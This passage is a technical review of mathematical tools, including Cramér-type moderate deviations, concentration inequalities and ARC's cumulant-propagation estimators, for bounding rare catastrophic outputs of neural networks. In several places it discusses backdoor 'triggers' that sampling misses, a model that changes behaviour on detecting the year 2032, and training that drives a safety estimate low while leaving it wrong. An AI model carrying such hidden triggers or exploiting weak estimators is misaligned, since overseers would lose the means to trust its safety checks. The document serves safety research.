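For n = 10,000, n^(1/6) is about 4.6, and a standard Gaussian exceeds that value with probability 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. The Berry-Esseen bound for the same n is 0.005 at best, thousands of times larger. But n^(1/6) gives only the order of magnitude of the range's upper end, because the constant a is usually unknown. At that end, x³/√n is also of order 1, so the theorem bounds the ratio but does not show that it is close to 1.

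The output of the quadratic network with 10,000 orthogonal weight vectors exceeds 4.64 standard deviations with probability 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is 1.56 times the Gaussian value.

The proof works by making the rare event common. It reweights the distribution of W by a factor proportional to exp(tW), a step called exponential tilting, and chooses t so that the new mean is x. (The thermodynamic average of Winer and Hanin uses the same kind of weighting, with the opposite sign.) If ψ(t) is the logarithm of E[exp(tW)] and Eₜ is the average under the new weights, then

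P(W > x) = exp(ψ(t) − tx) · Eₜ[exp(−t(W − x)); W > x],

where the last average counts only outcomes with W > x. About half of the reweighted probability lies above x, so an ordinary Berry-Esseen bound is accurate enough for the second factor. That factor is of order 1/(1 + t), so an absolute error of Δ becomes a relative error of about (1 + t)Δ. The first factor contains nearly all of the smallness, and one can approximate it with cumulants.

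### Correcting for skewness and tail weight

Most of the error in Cramér's ratio comes from skewness, which one can include in the approximation. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *Refined Cramér-type moderate deviations by Stein's method under dependence*, multiply the Gaussian tail by

exp(Γ₃x³/6 + (Γ₄ − 3Γ₃²)x⁴/24),

where Γ₃ and Γ₄ are the third and fourth cumulants of W. Keeping only the skewness term extends the range from n^(1/6) to n^(1/4), and keeping both terms extends it to n^(3/10). In the quadratic network with 10,000 units, the skewness term alone predicts a ratio of 1.60 and both terms predict 1.57, compared with the true value of 1.56.

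These ranges make a large difference for rare events. A one-in-a-billion event is six standard deviations from the mean. Ignoring constants, n^(1/6) reaches 6 at about 47,000 terms, n^(1/4) at about 1,300, and n^(3/10) at about 400.

For a given network, one could estimate the two cumulants, Γ₃ and Γ₄, from N random inputs. If the output is nearly Gaussian, their standard errors are about √(6/N) and √(24/N). At x = 6 the formula multiplies errors in Γ₃ by 36 and errors in Γ₄ by 54. With 7 million inputs, an error of one standard error in either cumulant therefore changes the estimated probability by about 10% or less. Estimating a probability this small to the same accuracy by counting events would take about 100 billion inputs.

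But the sample cannot confirm that the theorem applies. In the trigger example, a sample of 7 million inputs has less than a 1% chance of including a trigger. Without one, the estimates for the two networks are identical, although the trigger raises the true fourth cumulant by about 2. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that computing a correction does not supply the estimates a proof needs to justify it.

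### Moderate deviations for dependent terms

For dependent terms, E[exp(tW)] does not factor into one expectation per term. Chen and colleagues control it with Stein's method instead. Their theorem covers exchangeable pairs W and W′ that satisfy the linearity condition with constant a, under these assumptions:

- The jump |W′ − W| never exceeds δ.
- D = E[(W′ − W)² | W]/(2a) differs from 1 by at most δ₁(1 + |W|).
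- D never exceeds a constant θ.

The relative error is then at most a constant times θ³(1 + x³)(δ + δ₁), for x up to min(δ^(−1/3), δ₁^(−1/3))/θ. If δ and δ₁ are of order 1/√n, this gives Cramér's range. The theorem also allows a small remainder in the linearity condition.

Ross's Wasserstein bound for exchangeable pairs requires D to be close to 1 only on average, but here D must be close to 1 at every value of W, including the rare ones, and no jump can be large. The trigger violates the condition on jumps because a small change to the input can change the output by 100.

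*From p-Wasserstein Bounds to Moderate Deviations* (Fang and Koike, 2022) uses a family of distances, one for each p. The p-Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible value of (E|W − Z|^p)^(1/p) over all ways of constructing W and a Gaussian Z together. A larger p gives more weight to rare, large differences. By Markov's inequality, |W − Z| exceeds e ≈ 2.718 times this distance with probability at most exp(−p). For p slightly above x²/2, this probability bound is as small as the Gaussian tail at x. A bound of Cp/√n on the distance for every p up to n^(1/3) therefore gives Cramér's range, with an extra logarithm in the error.

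In the trigger example, the distance between the two networks' outputs is about 10⁻⁷ for p = 1 and 0.004 for p = 2, but about 50 for p = 10. A proof that bounds the distances for large p must therefore exclude such triggers.

One of Fang and Koike's theorems covers polynomials of Gaussian inputs. For the quadratic network with any hidden weights, their range is the smaller of

(2tr(S²)/λ²)^(1/4) and (2tr(S²)/√tr(S⁴))^(1/3),

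where S is the matrix of inner products between weight vectors and λ is its largest eigenvalue. They show that this condition is sharp for quadratic functions. The following table gives the range at width 1,000 and the actual probability that the output is more than four standard deviations above its mean. For a Gaussian this probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

| Weight vectors | Range (standard deviations) | P(more than 4 above the mean) | Ratio to Gaussian |
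|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 4.0 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 |
| Random directions, d = 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 |
| Random directions, d = 10 | 1.8 | 0.0019 | 60 |
| Every pair with inner product 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.0090 | 280 |
| All equal | 1.2 | 0.0099 | 310 |

The first two networks are within 0.02 of a Gaussian in total variation distance, but they exceed four standard deviations two to four times as often as a Gaussian does. The range in the last two rows is too short to be useful, since a Gaussian exceeds 1.2 standard deviations about 12% of the time.

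### Local dependence and convolutional layers

When each term depends on only a few others, the range shrinks as the neighborhoods grow. *Cramér-type moderate deviations under local dependence* (Liu and Zhang, 2021) assumes a finite exponential moment for the sum of absolute values in each neighborhood, so the terms need not be bounded. If the neighborhoods stay the same size and each term is of order 1/√n, the paper proves the optimal range, n^(1/6). Its bound on the relative error is proportional to κ², where κ is the number of terms whose enlarged neighborhoods overlap. For the earlier convolutional layer with a 3-by-3 kernel, κ is 289. On a 224-by-224 image, κ²/√n is about 370 before other constants, so the bound is uninformative.

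The theorem of Liu and colleagues for local dependence requires bounded terms. It applies directly to a layer with independent inputs if each unit takes at most s inputs and each input feeds at most d units. In the theorem, κ is the size of the combined neighborhood of up to four terms, which is at most 4sd. In the convolutional example, κ is at most 100. If the terms are ±1 before scaling and their sum has variance n, the theorem's range is 0.1 standard deviations times an unknown constant. Even if that constant were 1, reaching six standard deviations would require an image about 200,000 pixels on each side.

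These conditions also exclude triggers that many units share. Suppose 10,000 units each add 0.01 to the output whenever u·x exceeds 6. Each term is small, but together they add 100. Because all the units depend on the same rare event, the neighborhoods contain the whole layer and the theorem gives no useful range.

### Upper limits without a Gaussian approximation

For safety it can be enough to know that an event is rarer than some tolerance. Concentration inequalities give such upper limits without showing that the distribution is close to a Gaussian. Chatterjee's thesis *Concentration inequalities with exchangeable pairs* (2005) derives them for dependent variables. In the version that Ross presents, the linearity condition holds and there are constants B and C, neither of them negative, with

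E[(W′ − W)² | W]/(2a) ≤ BW + C.

If the exponential moments of W are finite, then for every t > 0

P(W ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2C + 2Bt)) and P(W ≤ −t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2C)).

The proof bounds m(θ) = E[exp(θW)]. The linearity condition and exchangeability give

m′(θ) = E[(W′ − W)(exp(θW′) − exp(θW))]/(2a).

For θ > 0, because the exponential function is convex, the difference of the two exponentials is at most θ|W′ − W| times their average. The assumption then gives m′(θ) ≤ Bθm′(θ) + Cθm(θ), which limits how fast m can grow. Markov's inequality converts the resulting bound on m into a bound on the tail.

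For the quadratic network with orthogonal weight vectors, small rotations of the input give B = √(2/n) and C = 1. (The output has finite exponential moments only for θ below 1/B, but the proof uses no others.) At width 1,000 and six standard deviations, there are three numbers to compare:

| | Probability |
|---|---|
| Gaussian approximation | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Actual probability | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Upper limit from the concentration inequality | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

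The Gaussian value is about 15 times too low. The upper limit is about 50 times too high, but it is still enough to prove that the event is rarer than one in a million. It would be too loose to estimate how often the event happens or to decide which of two networks is safer.

A more general version does not need the linearity condition. As *An Introduction to Permutation Processes (2024)* describes, one looks for a function F(x, x′) that changes sign when x and x′ are swapped and whose average given x is the centered output. Ross uses this version for the Curie-Weiss model, in which n spins worth +1 or −1 all influence each other. If m is the average spin, β the inverse temperature and h the external field, then

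P(|m − tanh(βm + βh)| ≥ β/n + t/√n) ≤ 2exp(−t²/(4(1 + β))).

This holds at every temperature, including β = 1 with h = 0, where Chen and colleagues note that the limiting distribution of the total spin is not Gaussian. For a trained network, one would still have to find F and bound how much F and the output change together.

### Lipschitz constants

For Gaussian inputs there is a simpler inequality. Suppose the output g never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs, so that L is a Lipschitz constant of the network. If x is a standard Gaussian vector, then

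P(g(x) ≥ E[g(x)] + t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2L²)).

The bound does not depend on the width, depth or number of inputs, and it holds for trained weights too. It can prove that an event is rarer than one in a billion only if the event's threshold is at least 6.4L above the mean. A small L also rules out the trigger, because the extra unit has slope 630 wherever it is active.

The inequality is weak because L depends on the function's steepest slope, however rarely that slope occurs. For 1,000 ReLU units with orthogonal weight vectors of length 1 and output weights 1/√1,000, the smallest valid L is 1. But the slope equals 1 only when every unit is active, which happens with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. At a typical input, about half the units are active and the slope is about 0.71. The output's standard deviation is 0.58, so the inequality gives an upper bound of one in a billion or less only for thresholds at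 least 11 standard deviations above the mean. At six standard deviations, the upper bound is 0.002.

This problem is usually worse in trained networks. Small, chosen changes to an image can often change a classifier's answer, so even the exact Lipschitz constant can be large compared with the typical slope. Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman proved in 2018 that computing this constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so an efficient general method probably does not exist. The usual substitute is the product of the norms of the weight matrices, which was about 33,000 times the typical slope in the earlier ten-layer ReLU network. Using this product in place of the typical slope divides the exponent by about a billion, so the upper limit stays close to 1 for any realistic threshold.

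## Experiments with fixed weights and random inputs

Upper limits that hold for every network are often too loose to be useful for deep ones. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, from May 2026, computes an estimate instead of a guaranteed limit. It uses the weights of one particular network to approximate its mean output over standard Gaussian inputs, without running the network on any input.

With one hidden layer of ReLU units, we replace each unit's value with its mean, |wᵢ|/√(2π), as in the earlier ReLU example. From the second hidden layer on, the pre-activations are sums of dependent, non-Gaussian terms, and the means have no such simple formula.

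### Propagating cumulants

The networks have L hidden layers of width n, with n inputs, n outputs and no biases. The weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n. The algorithm describes the values in each layer by their joint cumulants up to order K. K = 1 gives the means, K = 2 adds the covariances, and K = 3 adds the joint third cumulants, which would be zero for a Gaussian.

The calculation goes through the network one operation at a time:

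1. The input has mean 0 and the identity matrix as its covariance. Its other cumulants are all zero.
2. Multiplying by a weight matrix W changes the cumulants in a way that we can calculate exactly. For example, the covariance of pre-activations i and j is the sum of WᵢᵣWⱼₛ Cov[Xᵣ, Xₛ] over all units r and s in the layer below.
3. At the non-linear function φ, the algorithm expands φ in Hermite polynomials around each unit's estimated mean and variance. The new cumulants are then an infinite sum of products of the old ones, which the algorithm cuts off.
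4. After the last layer, the first cumulants are the estimate of the mean output.

With K = 2, this treats the pre-activations in every layer as jointly Gaussian. Higher orders correct for the departure from a Gaussian.

Cutting off the sum in step 3 causes trouble when the same unit appears twice in a cumulant. If the pre-activations Zᵢ and Zⱼ are jointly Gaussian, then

Cov[φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)] = Σₖ cₖ(i) cₖ(j) Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]ᵏ / k!, for k = 1, 2, 3, …,

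where cₖ(i) is the average k-th derivative of φ at Zᵢ. For two different units the covariance is typically of order 1/√n, so the terms shrink quickly. At width 256 that is about 0.06, and for ReLU units with standard Gaussian pre-activations, the second term is only 2% of the first. But if i = j, the covariance is the unit's own variance, which does not shrink with the width. Keeping only the first term then gives 0.25 for the variance of a ReLU unit, when the correct value is 0.34.

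An error of this kind does not average out, because the variance of each pre-activation in the next layer is a sum of positive terms, Wᵢᵣ² times the variance of unit r. If every unit's variance is 27% too low, this sum is also 27% too low at any width. The next layer's means depend on that variance, so they are wrong too.

Wu and colleagues therefore compute the cumulants with repeated units separately. They expand φ² itself to get the average of φ(Zᵢ)², instead of multiplying two truncated expansions of φ, and they treat higher powers the same way. For odd K they also track one extra sum, over cumulants of order K + 1 in which the units appear in pairs. For K = 1 this sum is the total variance of the layer. In networks with four hidden layers, the mean squared error fell like 1/nᴷ as the width n grew, but it did not fall when they removed both adjustments.

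Storing and multiplying the cumulants takes most of the memory and computation. At width 256 there are about 17 million third cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth cumulants, counting every ordering of the indices. For K ≥ 3, storing the highest-order cumulants in factorized form reduces the running time by a factor of about n without changing the answer.

### A guarantee that averages over weights

For a fixed depth and polynomial φ, Wu and colleagues prove that an estimate G(θ) from the factorized algorithm satisfies

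E[(G(θ) − m(θ))²] = O(ε²),

where m(θ) is the true mean of one output over random inputs. The running time is of order n/ε², provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n² and shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. Sampling needs about 1/ε² inputs and n² operations for each, so it takes n times as long. For larger ε, the running time in their theorem only matches sampling.

The expectation in this formula is over the weights θ, so the theorem bounds the algorithm's error only on average over random networks, even though the algorithm reads the weights of one network. If the mean squared error is ε², Markov's inequality implies that at most 1% of random networks have an error of 10ε or more. This does not show that a network someone has chosen or trained is among the other 99%. The theorem also does not cover ReLU, which is not a polynomial, although Wu and colleagues believe that the proof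 can be extended. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the theorem gives no guarantee at any particular width.

The Gaussian version fails, for example, when every unit in the first hidden layer has the same weight vector, of length 1. A pre-activation in the second hidden layer is then c·max(0, z), where z is a standard Gaussian and c is the sum of the weights into that unit. Applying ReLU again gives a mean of 0.399c if c is positive and 0 otherwise. With K = 2, the algorithm replaces c·max(0, z) with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, so it estimates 0.485c in the first case and 0.086|c| in the second. Both estimates are too high by 0.086|c|, and widening the layer does not help.

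### Accuracy at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, using five random seeds. They obtained the true means by running about 17 billion inputs through each network. They made the comparison by counting floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. Results for tanh and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, were similar to those for ReLU.

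These gains are in the number of arithmetic operations, but ARC notes that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimized it. At small widths, a higher K could also make the estimate worse.

In a separate experiment on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in the four-layer network with a function that is 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean output became a probability. The algorithm with K = 3 took about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. Its relative error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Sampling 5,695 inputs would give an estimate of zero 99% of the time at that probability. The algorithm outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

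This is much better than an absolute distance bound could guarantee, but the error is again a root mean square over random networks. The experiment used 205 networks, divided into seven groups by probability, and none had a trigger that was built in deliberately or produced by training.

### A test with 32 layers

ARC acknowledges that its methods "break down as the depth grows". To find better methods, it started a contest in 2026 with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The first prize round used random ReLU networks of width 256 and depth 32.

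*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) is a contest submission, not a peer-reviewed article. Keenan Pepper works at the company AE Studio. The second author is Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic. According to the paper's note on contributions, the model wrote the text and carried out some of the analysis, which the contest allowed. Most of the measurements are Pepper's own. At least one figure is inconsistent, since a table of errors lists a drop from 2.087 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.127 × 10⁻⁷ as a factor of 22, although it is nearly 26.

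Pepper's algorithm also differs from ARC's. A full set of third cumulants would have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times the entire computing budget, so the algorithm keeps only those in which one unit appears twice and fills in the rest with corrections learned from 499,000 random networks. On the contest's 50 public networks, its mean squared error was 1.50 × 10⁻⁵. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling with 6,130 inputs, which takes the same amount of arithmetic, had an error of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. The algorithm's error was therefore 3.9 times that of quasi-Monte Carlo, and it was 7.9 times that of a sampler that skips units that never become active.

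Pepper also found that one learned component took up 61% of the computation and contributed almost nothing. Without it, the method would lose to the two samplers by factors of only 1.35 and 2.5.

In another of Pepper's experiments, the algorithm received the true third and fourth cumulants of each pre-activation, and its error fell from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. So a Gaussian with two corrections describes single units well enough even at this depth, and the hard part is computing the corrections from the weights. In the last layers, the skewness of a pre-activation over inputs had a median absolute value of 0.43. For comparison, a gamma variable with that skewness exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations about 3.6 times as often as a Gaussian variable does, and by more than four about 16 times as often.

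The organizers' account, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), is consistent with the main finding and reports that the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, which a contestant wrote with the help of language models, surveys published entries and cites a measurement of ARC's own third-order method. The method's gain fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32, where it was also unstable. The survey does not state the baseline for these gains.

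Accuracy falls with depth because each layer receives the errors of the layers below and adds its own. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, divided by the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. At width 256, going from 4 to 32 layers multiplies this bound by 512 when K = 3. For the second phase, which runs until 17 October 2026, AIcrowd chose a width of 1,024 and a depth of 16 to make cumulant methods more competitive. This makes L/n 0.016, the same as for the four-layer networks where ARC's algorithm did well.

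### Estimates without proof

Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu introduced cumulant propagation in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) as one example of a more general kind of reasoning. If we know of no relationship between two quantities X and Y, we take E[XY] to be E[X]E[Y] by default, without proof that they are independent, and revise this if someone points out a relationship. The K = 2 algorithm does something similar when it sets all higher cumulants to zero.

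Number theory has an example of this. A number near x is prime with a frequency of about 1/ln x. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about 2.59 million pairs of primes that differ by 2 below one billion. But if x is odd, so is x + 2, which doubles the estimate to 5.19 million. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to 3.89 million, and doing the same for all the other primes gives 3.425 million. The actual count is 3,424,506. Mathematicians have not proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

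Heuristic estimates are worth using because they can be very accurate where no useful proof exists. There may well be no useful proof for a large trained network. The proved bounds for deep networks are often vacuous, and then they cannot help anyone choose between two models.

The first correction in this example was valid, but it made the estimate worse, moving it from 24% too low to 52% too high. We know this only because we have the true count. A heuristic estimate has no error bar that we can trust, and ARC concedes that an estimator of this kind "could have terrible performance".

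For rare events, the possible error is enormous. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. ARC uses this example to show the value of knowing a network's structure. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is 10⁻¹⁸, and about 3 million samples are enough to estimate it. Without independence, we can prove only that the probability is at most 10⁻⁶. Now suppose a trigger makes all three conditions true on one input in a billion. The individual probabilities can stay the same, and 3 million samples would almost certainly miss the trigger, but the true probability is at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate.

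In ARC's example, the independence comes from understanding the network, so the trigger would count as something the analysis missed. ARC generally holds that when a heuristic estimate fails badly, there must be a reason, and that a better argument could take it into account. The matching sampling principle is a more specific conjecture that every network has an explanation, no longer than a constant times the length of its list of weights, that lets an estimator match sampling. Given the time to run 1/ε² random inputs, the estimator's squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the output.

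The principle also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", meaning roughly that it deduces its answer from the network's structure and does not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. For example, if the estimator starts from a mean of 0 and sees the output 1 on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, it should answer 100/2ⁿ, whereas a sampler would answer 1. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", which makes the principle hard to test. Christiano, Neyman and Xu likewise left open whether any estimator can accept the good arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones.

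Whether a heuristic estimate or a proved bound is better depends on the use. An estimate can be good enough to compare two networks that were not selected using it. But ARC wants to train models until the estimated probability of catastrophe is low, and this training favors weights that make the estimate low, including weights for which it is wrong. A proved upper bound stays valid however the weights were chosen.

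### Structure in trained networks

ARC expects its current algorithm to be inadequate for trained networks. The algorithm starts from a Gaussian and tracks the lowest-order departures from it, which are the largest ones when the weights are random. In a trained network, a few particular higher-order cumulants could matter much more, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track.

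This is expected rather than measured, but one experiment provides weak evidence for it. The estimates are differentiable, so Wu and colleagues could use them to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on sampled inputs. They suggest this may be because the algorithm has good guarantees only for random networks, not for partly trained ones.

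For trained networks, they propose splitting the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a random remainder, following Terence Tao's distinction between structure and randomness. In the earlier quadratic network, for example, the structured part was the direction u that a training step had added to the weight vectors, and the output was still nearly Gaussian conditional on u·x. An algorithm given u could treat that direction exactly and use cumulants for everything else.

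In general, someone has to find the structure, and ARC wants to record it during training rather than rely on the finished weights alone. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so that no efficient method can extract anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, inspecting them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC also admits that it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

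### Rare outputs of small transformers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu (not Wilson Wu, the cumulant paper's first author) and Jacob Hilton tested estimates of the probability of rare events in trained networks. They used transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with one, two and four layers. In each event, the network gave a particular token, or piece of text, the highest score as the next token.

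The experiments used eight input distributions, in which each token is drawn independently from a distribution specific to its position. Some produced text resembling hexadecimal strings, others English words or Python code. About 4 billion random inputs from each distribution were enough to measure probabilities down to about one in a billion. The methods had to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ using only 65,536 runs of the model, too few to estimate them by plain sampling.

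Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling. They search for inputs that make the target token more likely, sample those inputs more often, and correct for the changed frequencies. One uses gradients to choose a new distribution for each input token, and the other finds such inputs with a random walk.

The other two extrapolate from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs. Gaussian Logit Difference fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then computes the probability that the gap closes. Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits the final activation vector into two parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 samples into more than 4 billion artificial ones.

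Both importance sampling methods did better than both extrapolation methods. Quadratic Logit Decomposition came next, and the Gaussian fit was barely better than plain sampling. The Gaussian fit is likely to be inaccurate because the target's score can equal the highest score but never exceed it, so the true distribution of the gap between them ends exactly where the Gaussian has to be accurate. The estimate also depends on the far tail, while nearly all the data used to fit the mean and variance come from the middle.

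The ranking might not carry over to the failures that matter most. Importance sampling needs to find inputs that lead towards the rare output. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If a search cannot find what triggers the behavior, importance sampling will miss it. Extrapolation can work without such an input, but only if the ordinary activations contain some sign of the behavior.

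### Activations over real text

The Gaussian inputs and independent tokens in these experiments are simpler than real data. Goldt and colleagues used a generator trained on real images, but they measured test errors, not distances from a Gaussian. Studies of language models on real text have measured the shape of activation distributions more directly, usually for other purposes.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Wes Gurnee and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring the distribution of pre-activations under fixed weights. Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of text through small trained language models and computed the skewness and kurtosis (the standardized fourth moment, which is 3 for a Gaussian) of each unit's pre-activation over those tokens. They were looking for units that respond to the same inputs in models trained from different random seeds, and found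 that 1 to 5% of units do. Those units had very high skewness and kurtosis because their pre-activations are usually negative and occasionally very positive. Most other units had a skewness of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3.

So a Gaussian may describe most units reasonably well but describe the units with the clearest function poorly. Comparing two sampled moments is also a weak test of the approximation, as the earlier trigger example showed.

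*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (James Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar shapes in Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The values entering the attention and multilayer perceptron blocks look roughly Gaussian. The intermediate values inside the blocks look more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a kurtosis of 6. These shapes come from histograms that pool many units. Such a histogram can have heavy tails even if each unit is Gaussian, because the units can have different variances.

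Pooling over token positions matters even more for very large activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) reports a few activations up to 100,000 times larger than others in the same model. They occur in a few fixed units, mostly at the first token and at certain punctuation marks, and their values hardly depend on the rest of the input. Such a unit is nearly constant over inputs at the first token, but its distribution over all positions is extremely non-Gaussian. If it equals 2,000 at one token in 1,000 and is a standard Gaussian elsewhere, its kurtosis is about 1,000. A definition of "random inputs" therefore has to specify how the token position is chosen as well as how the text is chosen.

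These outliers depend on how the model was trained. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Jungwoo Park and colleagues (2025) changed the optimizer and architecture to prevent outliers, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Its activations had an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for standard training. One dominant unit in a layer of about 2,000 is enough to produce a value as high as the second. The low value shows that extreme outliers are avoidable, but not that each unit, or the model's output, is Gaussian over inputs.

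Sparse features are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) decomposed the activations in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet into as many as 34 million features, each tied to a direction in the layer. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, so the average feature is active on less than one token in 110,000. A Gaussian could produce activity this rare, because a feature counts as active only when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold, and a Gaussian exceeds 4.3 standard deviations about that rarely. The size of the excess is more informative, because a Gaussian that passes 4.3 standard deviations does so by only about 0.2 on average. A feature that often goes several standard deviations past its threshold therefore cannot come from a Gaussian sum.
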